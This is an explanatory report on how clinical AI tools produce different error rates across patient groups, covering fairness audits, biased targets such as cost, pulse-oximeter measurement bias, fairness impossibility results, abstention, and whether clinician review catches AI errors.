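A study of children in intensive care gives a much less informative null result. For *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a warning system at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia from January to April 2026 without showing its alerts to staff. Every 30 minutes, the system estimated each patient's risk of a critical event, such as a cardiac arrest or an emergency intubation. The researchers had set the threshold in advance at a level that caught 80% of events in older data. In the new data, the system caught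 73% of 99 events, which occurred in 62 of 1,005 patients. The hospital's existing automated tool caught 39%.

The results by race were:

| Patient group | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval | P value for the difference from White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 83% | 72–93% | – |
| Other | 69% | 50–85% | .24 |
| Black | 57% | 33–81% | .07 |

Tweedy and colleagues found no P value below .05 and concluded that the system "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". They acknowledge that some groups had few events, which limited the power of the tests.

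A P value of .07 means that if the system were equally sensitive for Black and White children, chance would produce a gap of at least 26 percentage points about 7% of the time. It does not mean that the two groups probably have the same sensitivity. The best estimate of the gap is still 26 points, and the data are compatible with anything from no gap to about 50 points.

The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists. Suppose the true sensitivities are 83% and 57%, and a hospital records 50 events in White children and 15 in Black children, roughly the numbers the confidence intervals imply. The test that Tweedy and colleagues used would find a significant difference only about half the time, so a non-significant result from a study of this size cannot show that the gap is absent.

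Detecting smaller gaps requires far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 70%, a study needs about 290 events in each group. At 15 events every three months, this hospital would need almost five years to record enough events in Black children. Hospitals would have to pool their results to get an answer sooner.

The evidence that the system works less well for Black children is weak too. Tweedy and colleagues made five such comparisons, by sex, race, ethnicity and insurance. If there were no real differences, five independent tests would still have about a 30% chance of producing at least one P value of .07 or lower. They also report that the model showed no bias by sex, race or ethnicity in data from 2021 and 2022. The hospital can't yet conclude whether the system is fair, and it has good reason to keep collecting data.

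It is more useful to decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, then check whether the confidence interval excludes anything larger. The MASAI trial of breast screening did this for interval cancers, with a limit of 20%. By that standard, a study too small to rule out a larger gap would count as inconclusive rather than as proof of equality. A fairness audit must also measure the right error. The reassuring audit of the Epic Sepsis Model, for instance, did not compare how many sepsis cases the model missed in each group.

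### Under-diagnosis in chest X-rays

Public collections of chest X-rays are large enough to reveal gaps in error rates that data from a single intensive care unit could not. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three US collections, separately and together, with 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The models could flag a range of diseases or return "no finding". The study's under-diagnosis rate is the share of patients with a disease who received "no finding". If a hospital used such a model to decide whose scan to read first, those patients would wait longest.

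All groups had the same threshold, chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms across the whole collection. In the one collection with data on race and insurance, under-diagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It was often even more common among patients in two of these groups. For example, Hispanic women were under-diagnosed at a higher rate than White women.

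The same groups generally had fewer false alarms, so the model's errors leaned towards declaring these patients healthy. If their images were simply harder to classify, the model would be expected to produce more false alarms as well as more missed diagnoses.

The pattern did not hold in a collection from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health, where men and patients over 80 had the highest under-diagnosis rates. That hospital admits only patients with illnesses its doctors are studying, and the figure for the over-80s is based on few images. The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated how often a "no finding" result was wrong, and it tended to be wrong less often for women and younger patients than for men and older patients. Few young patients are ill, so a "no finding" result is more likely to be correct for them, even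 though a model may miss a larger share of those who are ill.

The diagnostic labels used as correct answers may also contain errors. Software extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. If radiologists overlooked disease more often in some patients, the labels would include those mistakes.

Error rates still differ between patient groups in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examines a model trained on images and text together. In the study's largest dataset, the under-diagnosis rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so small sample sizes don't explain the gap.

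### Searching for hidden groups

All these comparisons require that someone recorded the relevant trait, and often nobody has. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, cite a review of AI devices authorised in the United States, in which fewer than 4% of devices came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age. Even complete demographic records would not reveal that a model fails on patients with a particular implant.

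Bissoto and colleagues therefore used software to search for groups in which a model performs unusually well or badly. The model in question detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and they trained and tested it on 223,228 images from Stanford. The search works as follows:

1. A separate model, trained on ordinary pictures and captions, converts each X-ray into a list of numbers that describes its appearance.
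2. The software sorts the images into clusters that look alike and have similar scores from the heart model.
3. It assigns new test images to the same clusters, and the researchers calculate the error rates in each.
4. They compare each cluster with the available records to see which traits are unusually common in it.

The search produced 15 groups. The table compares some of them with groups taken directly from the records, all at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

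| Group | Source | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | – | 47% (45–49) | 94% |
| White patients | Records | 43% (41–45) | 94% |
| Black patients | Records | 60% (54–66) | 89% |
| Beam passes from back to front | Records | 59% (54–64) | 93% |
| Beam passes from front to back | Records | 46% (44–48) | 94% |
| Mostly men with a high body mass index | Search | 10% (0–20) | 95% |
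| Support devices such as tubes, interpreter needed | Search | 37% (30–44) | 96% |
| Pacemakers common, back-to-front beam | Search | 77% (68–86) | 76% |
| High scores from the heart model | Search | 98% (97–99) | 2% |

The gaps in these records are moderate. The direction of the X-ray beam matters about as much as race, probably because a front-to-back image magnifies the heart and makes its true size harder to judge. Black patients with an enlarged heart were more likely to be flagged than White patients with one, but false alarms were also more common among Black patients. This differs from the result of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who used other models and counted patients wrongly cleared of every disease. Findings about one disease or collection therefore don't reliably apply to another.

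The search found much larger gaps, with sensitivities from 10% to 98%, but part of that range comes from the method, because the software uses the heart model's own scores to form the clusters. A cluster of images with high scores will almost always have high sensitivity and low specificity, since the model flags nearly all of them, and a cluster with low scores will have the reverse. The clearest example is the last row of the table. It is useful to know that the model is unreliable on those images, but they don't represent a particular kind of patient.

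The groups with a recognisable trait are more informative. In the group with many pacemakers, the model wrongly flagged 24% of patients with normal-sized hearts, compared with 6% overall. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the model treats a pacemaker as a sign of an enlarged heart, but their evidence is limited because only 200 of the 22,281 test images had labels for pacemakers. In the group where many patients needed an interpreter, the model missed 63% of enlarged hearts, compared with 53% overall. Many of those patients also had tubes or other devices in the image, so the errors may be unrelated to language.

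Bissoto and colleagues tested whether the method can find real groups by adding two artificial marks to X-rays, a bright vertical line and a hospital tag, so that a model would learn to associate them with disease. The search correctly separated images with neither mark, one or both. The marks were deliberately conspicuous, and subtler traits may be harder to find. When the researchers replaced the model that describes the images with one trained on medical material, the search returned somewhat different groups. One consisted mainly of older patients, and the diagnostic model detected their enlarged hearts only 17% of the time. The group of heavier men no longer appeared.

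A hospital should therefore treat such groups as leads to investigate. Bissoto and colleagues suggest passing patients to a specialist if the model performs poorly on their group, even before anyone knows why. That would be a sensible precaution for the heavier men, since the model misses at least 80% of their enlarged hearts even at the favourable end of the confidence interval.

### Demographic labels in questions to language models

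Researchers can test a language model by changing a patient's description while keeping the medical facts the same. If the advice changes, a difference in illness cannot be the reason. But this test measures changes in advice, which are not always errors.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues used this design in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment. They recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some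 LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. High-income patients received more recommendations for advanced scans than low- or middle-income patients. All nine models showed these patterns, and no clinical guideline justified them.

Unlike under-diagnosis in X-rays, some of these differences involve more care rather than less. A patient labelled as homeless received more urgent advice, which could prevent a missed emergency or lead to an unnecessary procedure. A needless psychiatric assessment can also do harm, for example by distracting a doctor from a physical illness. The study shows that the label changed the advice, but without a correct answer for each case, it can't show which groups would suffer more errors.

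The cases also stated the patient's background outright. Real patients often reveal it indirectly, through how they write.

### Tone, typing errors and gender cues

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether a patient's writing style affects the advice that models give. They took patient questions paired with summaries of cancer cases that GPT-4 had generated, along with health questions posted on Reddit, and removed cases where the patient's sex was medically relevant. They altered each message in nine ways, some of which imitated patients who are anxious, have limited English or are unused to computers. Four models, including GPT-4, decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit or needed a test or other resource.

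The table shows how far some of the changes altered advice about managing at home, in percentage points relative to the original messages:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Errors towards less care |
|---|---|---|
| More colourful language | 12.9 (±4.7) | 5.9 (±1.9) |
| More uncertain language | 9.8 (±3.9) | 2.3 (±1.6) |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 (±3.1) | 5.1 (±1.8) |
| Gender removed | 7.4 (±3.0) | 3.3 (±1.7) |
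| Typing errors | 7.0 (±3.2) | 1.8 (±1.6) |

Tone had the largest effect on the advice. Typing errors changed the advice about as often as swapping the patient's gender, but led to fewer additional errors. Extra blank spaces, which carry no meaning, produced about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

These results do not show that these groups receive worse advice in practice. The researchers imitated how people with limited English or health anxiety might write, and did not collect messages from them. They also used a language model to change tone and gender, and it may have altered a detail that matters. A doctor may also have good reason to respond differently to a patient who sounds less certain about a symptom.

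To test that last possibility, researchers need to know how doctors respond to the same changes. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their recommendations more than clinicians did. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, made a larger comparison with 6,232 versions of clinical cases, five language models and ten physicians. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original case.

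On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the correct answer 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. When the patient used more colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, much more than the physicians' did. Qwen2.5-32B lost 16 points. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points with every kind of change, including those that affected only gender. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, never lost more than 4 points, but it started with the lowest accuracy.

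The researchers then looked only at cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the change. Averaged over all the changes, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on these cases, Llama-3.3-70B 3.5, Qwen2.5-32B 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B 14.2, while physicians gained 0.8. Restricting the cases this way makes it less likely that the rewritten messages described a different medical problem, but it also exaggerates the contrast with physicians, because the cases were chosen for the stability of the physicians' views.

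The direction of the errors also differed between this group's two studies. In the 2025 study, changes to the message made models recommend too little care more often. In the 2026 study, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the changes often made this worse. The studies drew partly on the same cases but tested different models, which may explain the difference. A clinic can't assume that an unusual writing style will always lead to too little care or always to too much.

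All five models in the 2026 study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. The test of ChatGPT Health, a product launched in 2026, found no significant effect of race or gender, but it had too little data to rule out a meaningful one.

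## Why does one threshold give patient groups different error rates?

Patient groups differ in how many of their members are at high or low risk. That alone can give them very different error rates under the same threshold, even if every score is correct. Faults in a tool's target, measurements or records can widen these differences or hide them.

### Two groups with perfect scores

Suppose that a tool gives every patient a score of either 5% or 20% and that the scores are perfectly calibrated in both of the hospital's patient groups. The hospital acts on any score above 10%. Each group has 1,000 patients:

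| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored 5% | 500 (25 have the condition) | 900 (45 have the condition) |
| Patients scored 20%, all flagged | 500 (100 have the condition) | 100 (20 have the condition) |
| Prevalence | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% (100 of 125) | 31% (20 of 65) |
| False-positive rate | 46% (400 of 875) | 9% (80 of 935) |

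A flag means the same thing in both groups, but a sick patient in group B is much less likely to get one. If a clinician reviews only flagged cases, they will see four in five of group A's sick patients but fewer than one in three of group B's.

The error rates differ because the groups have different mixes of risk. Most of group B's sick patients are among its 900 low-scoring members, and the tool has no information that separates them from healthy patients with the same score. Flagging the 45 sick patients in this low-scoring group would also flag 855 healthy people, or 19 false alarms for each case found. A hospital that chose a 10% threshold has decided to accept at most nine.

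The Epic Sepsis Model showed a similar pattern by age in Boston, with more missed cases among the youngest patients and more false alarms among the oldest.

### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links these measures. If p is the prevalence, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates, then

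FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from writing the ratio of false alarms to true alarms in two ways. This ratio is (1 − PPV)/PPV by the definition of PPV. It is also the share of patients who are healthy and flagged, (1 − p) × FPR, divided by the share who are sick and flagged, p × (1 − FNR). For group A, the equation gives 0.125/0.875 × 0.8/0.2 × 0.8, or 0.457, which matches the 46% in the table.

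Now suppose the hospital wants group B to have the same positive predictive value and sensitivity as group A. The equation then gives group B a false-positive rate of 22%, less than half group A's. Two groups with different prevalence cannot match on all three measures unless the tool raises no false alarms or finds no cases.

Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The vendor replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Both findings were accurate. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, high-risk ratings that were equally accurate for both groups had to produce some imbalance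 in the error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, without a threshold. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who have the condition receive the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do not have it also receive the same average score in both groups.

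All three can hold only if the groups have the same prevalence or the tool predicts perfectly. To see why, let x be the average score of people with the condition and y the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its prevalence, so

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

which rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The one exception is a tool with x = 1 and y = 0, which is always certain and always right. In the example, sick patients score 17% on average in group A and 9.6% in group B.

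Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting the three conditions requires nearly equal prevalence across groups or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to any method of assigning risks, including a doctor's judgement, so replacing the software with a person doesn't avoid it.

The two results do not set a minimum size for the gap that patients experience or prevent a hospital from equalising one measure, such as sensitivity. They also take the recorded outcomes as given. Chouldechova points out that calibration does not guarantee equal positive predictive values. If half of group A's flagged patients had a calibrated score of 40% and the other half 20%, while all of group B's had 20%, the positive predictive value would be 30% in group A and 20% in group B.

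The Boston model of emergency admissions shows the trade-off in real data. When the model did not use race, its published error rates imply that doctors admitted about 75% of the White patients and 62% of the Hispanic patients it flagged. Adding race brought those figures closer together, to about 74% and 69%, but widened the gap in sensitivity.

### The wrong target: cost in place of need

A tool can be well calibrated for an outcome other than the one the hospital cares about. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) studied commercial software that selects patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and more appointments. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

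The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to qualify.

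The cost predictions were accurate for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty with transport or getting away from work, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because the health system spent less on equally ill Black patients, a model that accurately predicted spending underestimated their need. An audit comparing the scores with costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

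To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital couldn't select patients this way because the procedure relies on illnesses recorded in the year that the software was meant to predict.

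In a separate experiment, the researchers tested a change that a developer could make. They trained new models on the same kind of data, again leaving out race, but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. That seems a small drawback for a programme meant to help the sickest patients.

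Doctors' review corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Healthcare Dive reports that using a health-based target reduced the bias by 84% in a simulation. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because it includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, but the laboratory results supported the same conclusion.

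### Faulty measurement: pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter usually clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device can miss low oxygen in people with darker skin. Suppose a tool raises an alert when measured oxygen saturation falls below 92%, but the device reads two points too high for some patients. Those patients get an alert only when their true saturation falls below 90%, so the hospital has in effect given them a lower threshold without meaning to.

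The error is harder to find when the same device helps define the diagnosis. Sleep clinics often judge the severity of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens, by counting events that lower the patient's oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, that first identified these events from airflow. Scoring by oxygen then picked up about 20% fewer in Black participants than in white ones. If a developer trained a model on the oxygen-based diagnoses, both its predictions and the diagnoses used to check them could understate the disease in Black patients.

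Researchers first reported the problem with skin tone nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test pulse oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. The trade magazine Sleep Review describes a study of the FDA's public clearance summaries for these devices, in which only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Some manufacturers may have run such tests without mentioning them in the summary.

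The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes updated recommendations on testing and labelling. To encourage manufacturers to relabel existing devices, the FDA also said it would generally aim to review a new label within 30 days if clinical data showed comparable performance across skin tones and the device had not changed. Healthcare IT News notes that the proposal excludes oximeters sold for general wellness or sport.

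The document is still a draft and would not be binding even in its final form. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finishing it was among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The International Organization for Standardization has updated its oximeter standard. In June 2026, the manufacturer Medtronic announced that the FDA had cleared a new system designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Hospitals will still have older devices, and the records that developers use for training contain years of readings from those devices.

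### Missing records

A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have a disease that is not in any record. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Designing equitable algorithms*, using a US health survey that tested participants' blood for diabetes and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed it. They trained a model to predict the doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. Compared with a measure that included the blood test, the model underestimated the risk in every group, and most in Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Unequal access to care probably explains part of this.

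Missing diagnoses also distort the audit. Suppose that two groups each include 100 people with diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed more of them in one group than in the other:

| | Better access to care | Worse access to care |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed | 80 | 60 |
| Diagnosed and flagged by the tool | 64 | 48 |
| Undiagnosed and flagged by the tool | 5 | 10 |
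| Sensitivity according to the records | 80% (64 of 80) | 80% (48 of 60) |
| True sensitivity | 69% | 58% |

The audit would show equal sensitivity, although the tool misses 11 more of every 100 sick people in the group with worse access. It would also count as false alarms the ten undiagnosed people in that group whom the tool correctly flagged.

Missing inputs can also affect a patient group's error rate. In the Californian study of pancreatic cancer, the method for handling missing measurements changed how many cancers the model detected in Black patients.

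### The same score, different risks

Scores can also be miscalibrated for one group even when the outcome data are sound. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained another model on the same survey, whose target included the blood test but whose inputs left out race and ethnicity. An estimated risk of 1% corresponded to an actual diabetes rate of about 0.5% in white patients and 1.6% in Asian patients. The model had to give people of the same age and body mass index the same score, although average risk differed between the groups.

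Earlier research suggested that screening is typically worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. The model would give a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a score of 1.15% and not recommend screening, even though the patient's true risk is close to 2%. Overall, it would fail to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and it would recommend needless screening for about 9% of white patients.

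Including race and ethnicity corrected these errors. Including them may not help when a model predicts a doctor's decision, as the emergency admissions model does, because race can then make the model better at repeating any unfair decisions in the records. Some people object to using race even when it improves predictions, because doing so may encourage the belief that racial groups are inherently different.

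### Telling a harmless gap from a harmful one

After correcting the diabetes model, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that at the 1.5% threshold it still missed 1.7% of white patients with diabetes, but fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. More white patients have a low risk, and the missed patients had scores at which screening would typically do more harm than good, so this gap doesn't indicate unfair treatment. Raising the threshold for Asian patients to equalize the rates would deny some of them a worthwhile test.

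Comparing patients with the same score is more informative. In the example at the start of this section, 5% of unflagged patients in each group have the condition, which is below the 10% threshold. If 12% of group B's unflagged patients had it instead, the hospital would be withholding care from 900 people whose risk, by its own rule, was high enough to act on. A hospital can check for this by following patients who score just below the threshold and counting how many in each group develop the condition.

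That check requires a trustworthy outcome measure. Using cost as the outcome would have hidden the problem in the care-management software, so Obermeyer and colleagues compared illness at each score. For pulse oximeters, an arterial blood sample provides an independent measurement. For undiagnosed diabetes, the hospital needs blood tests from people whom doctors have not chosen to test.

*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out when a common threshold is best for every group. The scores must be calibrated in each group, and each kind of error must be equally harmful across groups. The argument also depends on errors in measuring the outcome not differing between groups and on limited resources not restricting the choice of threshold. If follow-up tests are riskier for older patients, for instance,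 a false positive harms them more, and the right threshold for them may be higher.

Even a calibrated tool can serve a group badly. If the tool ignored everything that distinguishes group B's patients from one another and gave each of them a score of 6.5%, it would still be calibrated for that group, but it would flag none of them and miss all 65 cases. Low sensitivity is therefore a reason to ask whether another test or a better model could identify the patients at higher risk.

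A gap in error rates can by itself be strong evidence of a fault. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a study in which speech-recognition systems made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers, probably because the training data included too few Black speakers. Transcribing one group's speech should not be much harder than transcribing another's. Predicting disease is different because the distribution of risk often varies between groups.

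### How abstention can widen the gaps

A tool that withholds its least confident answers may become more accurate for one group and less accurate for another. Suppose that a tool is confident about 800 of the 1,000 patients in each of two new groups, C and D:

| | Confident answers | Unsure answers | Accuracy if it answers everyone | Accuracy if it withholds unsure answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
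| Group C | 800, of which 95% are right | 200, of which 70% are right | 90% | 95% |
| Group D | 800, of which 85% are right | 200, of which 90% are right | 86% | 85% |
| Both groups | 1,600, of which 90% are right | 400, of which 80% are right | 88% | 90% |

Withholding the unsure answers improves overall accuracy by two points but widens the gap between the groups from 4 points to 10. In group D, clinicians receive mostly cases the tool had answered correctly, while most of the tool's errors go unreviewed. This could happen if the model relies on a sign that is misleading in that group, such as treating a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart. The combined risk-coverage curve would show only the overall improvement.

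*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found a similar problem across diseases. It tested models that use health records, chest X-rays or both to identify 25 conditions in intensive care patients. The best standard model had an average AUROC of 0.74 when it answered every case. Withholding more of its uncertain answers should have raised this, but the AUROC averaged 0.71 across all levels of coverage (the share of cases answered). Results varied widely between conditions and were worst where the model's probabilities were far off for patients who had the condition.

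Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to miscalibration that affects the rarer class, here the patients with the condition. That model's calibration error averaged about 2% across all patients but 49% among those with the condition. The 49% figure does not prove that the scores were miscalibrated in the sense used elsewhere in this report, because the method measures how far the scores of patients with the condition fall below 100%. Even the perfectly calibrated scores in group A would have an error of 83% by this method, since the group's sick patients score only 17% on average.

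Sending only the tool's least confident answers to a clinician can still endanger patients with rare conditions. A 5% risk score counts as 95% confidence that the patient is healthy, so the rule keeps that answer and defers patients scored 20% first. In the two-group example, the rule could send half of group A to a clinician but only a tenth of group B, and no clinician would review the 45 missed patients in group B.

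Giving rare conditions more weight in training reduced the models' errors among patients who had them, but did not reliably improve abstention. All the data came from one collection of intensive care records, and the study compared conditions, not demographic groups. A hospital that plans to use abstention should therefore draw a separate risk-coverage curve for each patient group and count the sick patients in each group whose cases never reach a clinician.

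## Why have a person review the decision, and does review catch the errors?

Hospitals usually guard against an AI tool's mistakes by having a clinician check its output before it takes effect. Clinicians do catch mistakes this way, but in experiments they also follow wrong advice when they would have done better without it, and they reject good advice. Review can therefore leave patients better or worse off than the tool alone would.

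### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer often knows things that are not in the record. A patient may have stopped taking a drug last week, or a nurse may have drawn blood from an arm with a drip, which dilutes the sample and distorts the results. In the MASAI breast screening trial, radiologists recalled some women with low AI risk scores because the women had reported symptoms such as a lump.

A doctor at the bedside can also notice when a case is outside the tool's range. Software designed to identify only three causes of breathlessness will still rank one of them as most likely when the patient has a fourth, and a model trained on data from adults will still produce a score for a child.

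A reviewer can listen to objections from patients, relatives and nurses and change the decision. A risk score can't take account of an objection if the record has no field for it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes interviews in which clinicians regarded the ability to override a system as a safety feature they would not give up.

A patient can ask a human reviewer for reasons, and an employer or a court can hold the reviewer responsible. This accountability gives the reviewer a motive to look carefully, and it is one reason some laws require human review.

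### How review can fail

A doctor who has only a few seconds for each case, or who approves everything, signs off on decisions without checking them. The hospital may then be worse protected than if it had no reviewer, because managers who believe that someone is catching the errors have less reason to test the tool or set a cautious threshold.

Review can also shift blame to clinicians. A doctor can be blamed for accepting a wrong score or for overruling a correct one, yet the doctor often can't see how the tool reached its answer and had no say in the hospital's choice of tool or threshold. It is unclear how often clinicians take the blame in practice. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely measure it.

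The third objection is that a reviewer can make a good tool worse. Suppose that a tool is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors but also wrongly overrules a share w of the correct answers. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

If the tool is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, review removes 5 errors per 100 cases. But the reviewer may also wrongly overrule some of the 90 correct answers, and review reduces total errors only if that happens to fewer than 5.6% of them. For a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, the limit falls to about 1%. A reviewer who reduced errors with an older tool may therefore add errors with a more accurate one. This calculation counts all errors equally, so it can undervalue a reviewer who prevents missed cancers but causes extra false alarms.

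### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Early experiments found that doctors corrected far fewer errors than the case for review assumes. In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' own ratings were correct this often:

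| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong.

Many people hoped that tools would be safer if they explained their answers. Jabbour and colleagues, whose later experiment on deferral appears above, tested this in a study published in JAMA in 2023. As AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes, clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Some clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of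 each prediction. The figures in McKnight's Senior Living imply these levels of diagnostic accuracy:

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% |

The biased predictions hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard ones helped it. Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. An image-based explanation shows which parts of an X-ray influenced the model, but not whether those parts justify the diagnosis.

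Both experiments used tools that return a rating or a probability. Language models give advice in fluent prose, and doctors can consult them as they would a colleague. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of whether training protects doctors from such advice when it is wrong. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered unaltered advice, while the other half were offered advice in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

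Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed advice. Their leading diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, leading diagnoses in those cases were correct about 29 percentage points less often. But using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

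The trial shows that a 20-hour course is not enough to make doctors reliable at catching errors. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial also doesn't show whether doctors would do better without it. Errors in half of all cases are far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real tool.

### Comparing the pair with the tool alone

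Even when an AI tool's advice helps doctors on average, a doctor using the tool may do worse than the tool alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. That shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small effect.

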